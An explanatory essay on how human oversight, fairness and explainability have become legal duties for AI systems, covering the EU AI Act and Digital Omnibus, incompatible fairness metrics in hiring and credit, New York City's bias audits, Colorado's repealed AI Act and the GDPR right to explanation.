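# Human oversight, fairness and explainability as legal duties for autonomous systems

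## How does an ethical principle become a legal duty?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system in use. Oversight, fairness and explainability are among the ethical principles that expert bodies have long recommended to AI developers and that lawmakers have begun to impose on them. These principles matter most for software that affects people's chances in life, such as programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers, and for machines that act without human approval, such as driverless cars.

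Most regulators have stopped at ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, observes in an introductory note to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU went further and adopted binding rules in 2024. Human oversight, for example, started as advice and now has its own article in the Act.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body appointed by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group set out seven requirements for AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. It also named three approaches to oversight, which ERA Portal Austria, a research-policy site, lists in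 its summary, *AI Ethics Guidelines*. Software that sorts job applications can illustrate all three.

- Human in the loop: a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. A recruiter signs off every rejection before it goes out.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The software sends the rejections, and a recruiter watches the results and can halt it.
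- Human in command: people decide whether, when and within what limits to use the system, without following each action. Managers allow the software for warehouse jobs only and review once a year whether to keep it.

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. When legislators passed the AI Act five years later, they referred to the guidelines in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, according to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 7*. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, on ai-act-law.eu, restates all seven requirements and calls them non-binding. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a later amendment, explains that recitals have no binding force by themselves, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles. The guidelines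 therefore remain an aid to interpreting the Act.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight binding by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Robustness also has its own article, but fairness does not and appears mainly as a duty to look for bias in data. None of the requirements for high-risk systems covers environmental well-being.

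The legislators also narrowed the scope from AI in general, which the experts had addressed, by sorting AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes. They banned nine practices, including social scoring, and left most systems almost untouched. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, the level just below the bans. The Act subjects these systems to its strictest requirements because of their intended purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains the two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act. It can also serve one of the eight areas of use in Annex III, such as education or employment, as software for sorting job applications does.

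Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it. If a software company sells a recruitment tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Both definitions come from the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, which defines 68 terms. "Human oversight" is not one of them, so the content of the oversight duty depends on how people interpret words like "effectively".

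### Rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between two forms that a legal command can take. A rule attaches a fixed result to stated facts. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit: a driver who exceeds it has broken the law, one who keeps to it has not, and no other circumstance counts. "Drive at most 50 km/h" is a rule of this kind. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is an open standard, and whoever applies it has to consider the fog, the traffic and the school on the corner. (An open standard in this legal sense has nothing to do with the technical standards that engineers write, which come up below.)

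*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from open standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what an open standard requires afterwards, for the case at hand. A rule such as a speed limit takes more work to write, because somebody must study the problem and choose a number in advance. A standard that requires a reasonable speed takes less work to write but more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and each court has to work it out.

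A precise rule is worth its cost if it applies to enough cases before it becomes obsolete. Suppose the rule costs a million euros to work out and saves a thousand euros in every later case. It pays for itself after a thousand cases. A speed limit easily reaches that number because it governs millions of journeys on roads that hardly change. A precise rule about how a recruiter should supervise a particular kind of software might be obsolete before the thousandth case, and the legislature would then have to pay for another.

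The main argument for open wording is that it can still apply when technology changes quickly, and the AI Act's history supports this. Legislators wrote the Act before the wide use of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and taking actions with little or no approval at each step. A rule requiring a person to approve every output would have suited a program that recommends one candidate at a time, but it would have been almost unusable for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions in an afternoon. The word "effectively" applies to both, although nobody is sure what it requires for agents. Waiting also lets a regulator see what companies have tried and what it cost them, and so judge better what to ask of the next one.

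Because of that flexibility, companies must invest in compliance before they know exactly what the law requires, so some will spend too much and others too little. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) surveyed more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia. It found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out. The survey covered only documents, not companies' attempts to comply, so it does not show how much trouble this gap causes in practice.

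### Who supplies the meaning, and when

A company that sells recruitment software in the EU can learn what "effectively" means before a court rules on it, because several other bodies interpret the word first.

The Commission has issued guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system and on the banned practices, and in May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These guidelines are advice. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, notes that the ones on the definition of an AI system are not legally binding. Companies still have reason to take the Commission's guidelines seriously, since it also enforces parts of the Act.

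Technical standards have a stronger effect. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A provider that chooses its own method instead has to convince the regulator that the method is good enough. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the purpose of the standards as making it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. No harmonised standard for human oversight exists yet, only a draft.

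Harmonised standards do not fit neatly into Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. The legislature writes an open legal standard, and technical committees then turn it into something close to a rule, ideally before companies have to act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues object that industry helps write these documents and could weaken the constraints on its own products. Industry remains involved because few people outside it know the products well enough to write a usable technical standard, but this does not remove the conflict of interest.

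Before putting the software on the market, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a process called conformity assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, independent assessment bodies have a role only for biometric systems such as facial recognition, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. So the company that sells the software is the first to decide whether a recruiter can effectively oversee it.

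Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can later disagree. If one corporate group makes both the software and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the provider instead, while customers outside the group stay under national authorities. The supermarket chain and its supplier may then answer to different regulators over the same tool.

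The last step is in the courts, where a company can challenge a regulator's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what an EU law means. No court has yet ruled on a breach of Article 14, because the duty does not apply yet.

It was due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The legislators' reasons included late technical standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the same delays.

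The Commission had proposed that the duties start within six or twelve months of its decision confirming that standards and compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The plan also set final dates that would have applied even without such a decision. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates alone. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply with the statute without them. A system already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its provider significantly changes its design.

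### Three kinds of ambiguity

People who call these laws vague can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one kind of vagueness may do nothing for another.

Some of the trouble comes from words of degree, such as "effective", "meaningful" and "appropriate". A recruiter with ten minutes for each application can oversee more than one with ten seconds, but people disagree about how much is enough. Legislators often explain one such word with another. In the Omnibus, they required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against AI-made sexual images of real people, and described adequate safeguards as state-of-the-art measures that prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Legislators can also lower a demand without abandoning it. Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff; since July 2026 they have had to take measures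 to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A technical committee or a court can settle a question of degree by setting a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

Even when a duty's content is clear, it can be unclear who owes it. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If the supermarket's recruiters approve every recommendation without checking it, the fault might lie in the provider's design or in the supermarket's staffing. Roles can also pass from one actor to another, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces these changes across the Act's six categories of actor.

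AI agents make this harder. Suppose the chain buys a general office agent and tells it to rank applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a business legally becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, however, the agent may have been high-risk from the day of sale, unless the original provider had consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials pointed to such uses. Even with a numerical threshold for "effective", the chain would still not know which of the two companies has to meet it.

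The word "fair" raises a different problem because it has several definitions that can be incompatible. The expert group acknowledged in 2019 that there are "many different interpretations of fairness", a line highlighted in *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a personal summary of the guidelines. For example, a lender might be able to predict perfectly who will repay, with 60 of 100 applicants repaying in one group and 40 of 100 in another. If the lender approves exactly those people, each applicant gets the decision their own conduct would justify, but the groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%. To bring both rates to 50%, the lender must refuse ten people who would have repaid and approve ten who will not. Both policies have defenders who call them fair. Somebody has to choose between the definitions, because better data would not help a lender who already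 has perfect information, and neither would a stricter threshold.

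## What does a duty of fairness require when fairness has several definitions?

Even the lender who could predict every repayment had to choose between two ideas of fairness. Real software also makes mistakes, so there are more measures people might want to be equal across groups, such as how often the software is right about the applicants it recommends or how often it passes over a good one. Outside a few unusual cases, no tool can make all of these measures equal at once. Lawmakers in Washington, New York City and Brussels have differed over which ones to look at, and some have avoided choosing.

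### Four measures of one hiring tool

Suppose the supermarket chain's software recommends applicants for interview, and the chain later learns which applicants were qualified. Four measures describe the results for any group:

- Selection rate: the share of all applicants whom the software recommends.
- Precision: the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. Statisticians also call it the positive predictive value, or PPV.
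- Miss rate: the share of qualified applicants whom the software fails to recommend, also called the false negative rate, or FNR.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of unqualified applicants whom the software recommends anyway.

Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the software selects are qualified (its precision), and it rejects 20% of the qualified applicants (its miss rate).

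In group A, the system recommends 400 of the 500 qualified people. Those 400 make up 80% of its recommendations, so it recommends 500 people in total, 100 of them unqualified. In group B, it recommends 160 of the 200 qualified people and 40 unqualified people, for a total of 200.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended | 500 | 200 |
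| Recommended but unqualified | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The vendor can truthfully say that recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and that qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in either. A critic can correctly reply that an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, and that group B's selection rate is only 40% of group A's.

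### Why the measures conflict

The unequal false positive rates follow from a mathematical identity, not a programming fault. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) sets out this identity for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but it applies equally to hiring.

Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Among N applicants, the software recommends pN × (1 − FNR) qualified people. For each of them it also recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people; at a precision of 80%, that is one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people recommended, and dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

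FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the first factor, which depends only on the share of people in each group who are qualified.

An engineer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. Lowering group A's rate to 5% at the same precision would limit the software to recommending 25 unqualified and 100 qualified people from that group, so it would miss 400 of the 500 who are qualified. Raising group B's rate to 20% at the same miss rate would mean recommending another 120 unqualified people, which would reduce precision in that group to 50%. The selection rates would then still differ, at 50% for group A and 32% for group B.

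Chouldechova wrote about a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica had objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims were accurate, because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and a score that met the defenders' standard was therefore bound to have unequal errors of the kind ProPublica found.

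Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% in each group turn out to be qualified, and likewise for other scores. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so the chain would face the same limit if it replaced the software with recruiters who estimate each applicant's chances.

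Equal base rates would remove the conflict completely. If 35% of each group were qualified, all four measures in the table could match. Perfect prediction would remove only the part of the conflict that concerns errors. A yes-or-no tool can also remove that part without perfect prediction if it never recommends an unqualified person, since both false positive rates are then zero. The selection rates of a perfect tool would still differ, as the lender's approval rates did, with a ratio of 0.40.

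The mathematics also assumes that we already know who is "qualified", but an employer has to decide who counts as a good worker, perhaps from managers' ratings of past staff. If managers have underrated people from group B, the true gap in base rates is smaller than the recorded one, and software that repeats the managers' mistake can look accurate. COMPAS has a similar problem because the records show who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police look. Disputes about fairness are therefore often about how the outcome is measured, and discrimination law allows people to argue about that.

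### The four-fifths guideline and its uncertain future

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral policy that harms one protected group much more than others, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the policy by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

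In 1978, federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a four-fifths guideline for judging when a difference in selection rates is large enough to matter. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below four-fifths does not prove discrimination, and an employer with a higher ratio may still be found to have discriminated.

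The guideline's initial test is therefore based on the selection rate, regardless of who was qualified. At 0.40, the supermarket's software falls far short of the threshold. The base rates of 50% and 20% become relevant later, when the chain has to defend its definition of a qualified applicant.

Federal officials are now abandoning this approach. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department's stated reason, in a press release, is that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders countered that the Supreme Court has for years treated the two halves of Title VII, on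 intent and on impact, as compatible. They also objected that the department relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from federal hiring regulations effective 31 July 2026, with limited practical effect on private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the withdrawal as still to come. The agency has meanwhile shifted the focus of its enforcement plan from disparate impact to intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

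Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and an opinion from the Justice Department does not bind the courts. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. A rejected applicant can still sue over the supermarket's software, but has less reason to expect a federal agency to take up the case. The two sides may also soon have no official benchmark to argue about.

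### New York City's published ratio

New York City legislators adopted the same measure without a threshold. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law creates no obligation when an audit reveals a disparity, so the chain would have to publish its ratio of 0.40 but could keep using the tool.

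Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each group score above the median, the published ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to group A and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, nobody from group B gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, though they are criticizing the metric that such a company has to use.

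The rules also leave open whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The two kinds of audit can give different ratios if recruiters correct the software's disparities or add their own.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants (about 3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't see which case applies. Researchers can count the employers that comply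 but not those that don't, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

An employer may also have good reason not to publish its results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination suit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.40 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in the earlier study's 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. In their own larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, 53% of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%. But employers decide whether to publish, so neither collection is a representative sample of the tools in use.

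Gerchick and colleagues also found that 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most-selected group. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis of comparison. About 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data outnumbered the rest. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was under study, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so one employer's audit could rest mostly on data from others.

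In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

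These 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the Comptroller's figures are weak evidence about the majority that had not. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement; their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would gain from it.

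The race and sex categories in Local Law 144 come from a report that employers file with the EEOC. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end that report, and its commissioners have since voted 2–1 to do so, according to WVAS's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now have to write its own list of categories.

### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

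Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set an open standard instead of a number. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 amid heavy criticism from industry, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer.

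On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's AI Act. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still keep records and disclose their use of automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

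Under the old Act, the supermarket chain would therefore have had to show reasonable care over its ratio of 0.40 without knowing whether a court would look at selection rates or errors. Under the new Act, it mainly has to tell applicants about the software, though ordinary discrimination law still covers the outcome.

### Justification and data in EU law

Under EU equality law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the criterion and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU equality law has no counterpart to the four-fifths guideline, and judges decide both the disadvantage and the justification on the facts of the case.

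*Seymour-Smith*, which reached the Court of Justice in the 1990s, shows how much this leaves to judgment. British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89 that would have easily passed the American guideline. The Court thought the figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for years. A majority of the House of Lords then found the persistent gap large enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

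In the supermarket example, a ratio of 0.40 would very probably count as a disadvantage. The chain would then have to show that its software served a legitimate aim and that a less harmful method would not have achieved it. Equal precision and equal miss rates might help the chain's case, but no provision makes them decisive.

The AI Act adds duties about data. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B count as qualified in the data, a provider can't tell from Article 10 whether the difference is a bias to correct or a fact about the applicants.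 Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act doesn't adequately address the fairness of the decisions that AI agents make.

A provider can't calculate any of the four measures by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, and EU data-protection law generally forbids companies from processing such data. Article 10 originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to other companies and systems. Under Article 4a, companies may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. They may still lack the data, because applicants can decline to state their ethnicity, and the gaps in New York's audits suggest that many will.

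### Fixed measures or case-by-case judgment

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that EU equality law can't be reduced to a test that software runs by itself. They found no consistent threshold in the case law for how large a disadvantage has to be. Judges also decide case by case which groups to compare and what evidence is sufficient. Wachter and her colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate, because what counts as unequal treatment depends on the setting. On this view, an engineer who programs in a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, is making a decision that a court should make.

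Their point is clearest when a single ratio misleads. Suppose the chain selects half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs, whatever their group. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A apply for warehouse jobs, 800 of 1,000 in group B apply for office jobs, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the overall selection rates are 42% and 18%. The ratio is 0.43, although the chain treats both groups alike within each job. Whether the chain should be held responsible for the overall gap depends on why the groups apply for different jobs, and perhaps on whether its advertisements steered them there, neither of which is included in any formula.

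Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that companies report a standard statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It sorts people by a relevant factor, such as the job they applied for, and then compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. Judges would use it as evidence but would still decide which factors are legitimate.

Case-by-case judgment depends on somebody bringing a case, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else. A vendor with a hundred customers can't ask a court about each of them, but it can calculate a ratio before the sale, and a regulator with few staff can compare thousands of ratios. Kaplow's reasoning about when rules are worth the effort of creating them also supports using a rule here, because hiring software makes many similar decisions.

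However, New York's auditors could not agree on how to calculate even a simple ratio. A pass mark also gives companies a target, and *Null Compliance* describes strong incentives to aim for 0.8 even though it is only a convention. The supermarket could reach 0.8 by recommending 250 people from group A and 200 from group B, but it would then miss at least half of the qualified people in group A. Or it could keep recommending 500 people from group A and recommend 400 from group B, at least 200 of them unqualified. If it adjusted scores by race to reach 0.8, it would be doing what the Justice Department accuses the Uniform Guidelines of encouraging.

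These objections are strongest when a number decides the case, and weaker when it only obliges somebody to ask for a justification. Under the 1978 guideline, a low ratio required the employer to defend its selection procedure. New York's legislators kept the ratio but left out that requirement, so the chain could publish 0.40 every year without any city official asking how it decided that only a fifth of group B was qualified.

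## What must a legally required explanation contain?

Applicants rejected by software usually want to know why, and laws in the EU and the United States entitle some of them to an answer. A ratio of 0.40 between two groups of applicants doesn't explain why the software rejected any one person. Lawmakers and judges agree that the explanation must be accurate and understandable, but even a very simple decision can have several accurate explanations that point to different causes.

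### One refusal with several accurate explanations

Suppose a lender's software has learned from past loans to score applicants with this formula:

Score = 4 × income − 3 × debts + 2 × years in current job

Income and debts are measured in tens of thousands of euros, and the pass mark is 20. One applicant earns €40,000, owes €20,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 16 − 6 + 4 = 14, so the lender refuses her.

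To say which factor counted most against her, the lender has to compare her with a baseline. The average approved applicant earns €50,000, owes €10,000 and has been in the job for five years, which gives 27 points. The average across all applicants is lower, at 20.5 points, for someone who earns €45,000, owes €5,000 and has been in the job for two years. The table shows how many points she loses on each factor.

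| Compared with | Income | Debts | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Average of all applicants | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The applicant's main problem is her short time in the job when she is compared with approved applicants, but her debt when she is compared with all applicants. In the second comparison, her time in the job does not count against her.

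A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. She is 6 points short, so €15,000 more income, paying off the whole debt, or three more years in the job would each have been enough.

All of these statements are accurate, but they suit different purposes. If she wants to apply again next year, a counterfactual is the most useful. If she suspects that the lender disadvantages young people, the comparison with approved applicants is more revealing, because older people have had more time to build up years in a job. If the lender has confused her file with someone else's and she has no debts, she needs to see the figures it used, since correcting the debt figure would bring her score to exactly 20. If the law requires only "the reason", the lender can choose the explanation least awkward for it.

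### Explanations for customers, deployers and regulators

EU law has separate provisions for the affected person, the deployer and the regulator, who need quite different information.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them by automated means alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. If a loan officer reads an applicant's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant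 may have a right under Article 86 even if Article 15 doesn't help her.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its start date is open to argument because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on it to determine which systems are high-risk.

A bank that buys the scoring software is a deployer. Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions. These have to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, its limitations and the oversight measures. The bank needs to know how often people who score 20 repay, for instance, and whether the provider tested the software on self-employed applicants. (Whether such information makes people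 better overseers is a separate question for experiments.)

The bank owes the customer an explanation, but the provider knows how the software works. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a bank could buy a system with very little of this capacity. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen such gaps in knowledge between the companies that build a model, those that turn it into a product and those that use it.

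Regulators can ask for much more. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on the system's general logic, design choices, data and testing, and market surveillance authorities can demand the source code if they can't check compliance any other way. Data-protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. Their staff have a duty of secrecy, so a lender has less reason to withhold its formula from them than from a customer who might pass it to a competitor.

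### The 2017 dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them under a contract or with the person's consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The GDPR's articles never use the phrase "right to explanation", and only recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards.

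*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concludes that companies only had to describe how their systems work in general. The right to an explanation appears only in a recital, which is not binding, and legislators had considered putting it in the articles but left it out. The words "meaningful information about the logic involved" also appear in Articles 13 and 14, which cover the notices companies give when they collect data. Companies give these notices before any decision is made, so the notices can't contain the reasons for one. The paper argues that the same words should have the same meaning in Article 15.

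Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who needs it to exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be neatly separated from explaining its decisions. In the loan example, an applicant who knows the formula, the pass mark and her own data can work out exactly why she failed.

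Selbst and Powles had the better argument about the purpose of an explanation, since a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who has to guess the grounds for it. But their point that a person can work out the decision from a description of the system holds only for simple systems. Nobody could do this for a model with thousands of inputs.

### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

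The dispute reached the Court of Justice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information that indicated very good credit. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain why she was refused despite such a good rating.

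An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, and another court then had to decide what information the agency should give CK. That court's expert wanted her to have the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

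The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It used recital 71 to interpret the article and reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court also compared translations of "meaningful" in the GDPR. Some are closer to "useful" and others to "relevant" or "significant", and the court treated these meanings as complementary.

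The company must explain concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The customer must also be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.

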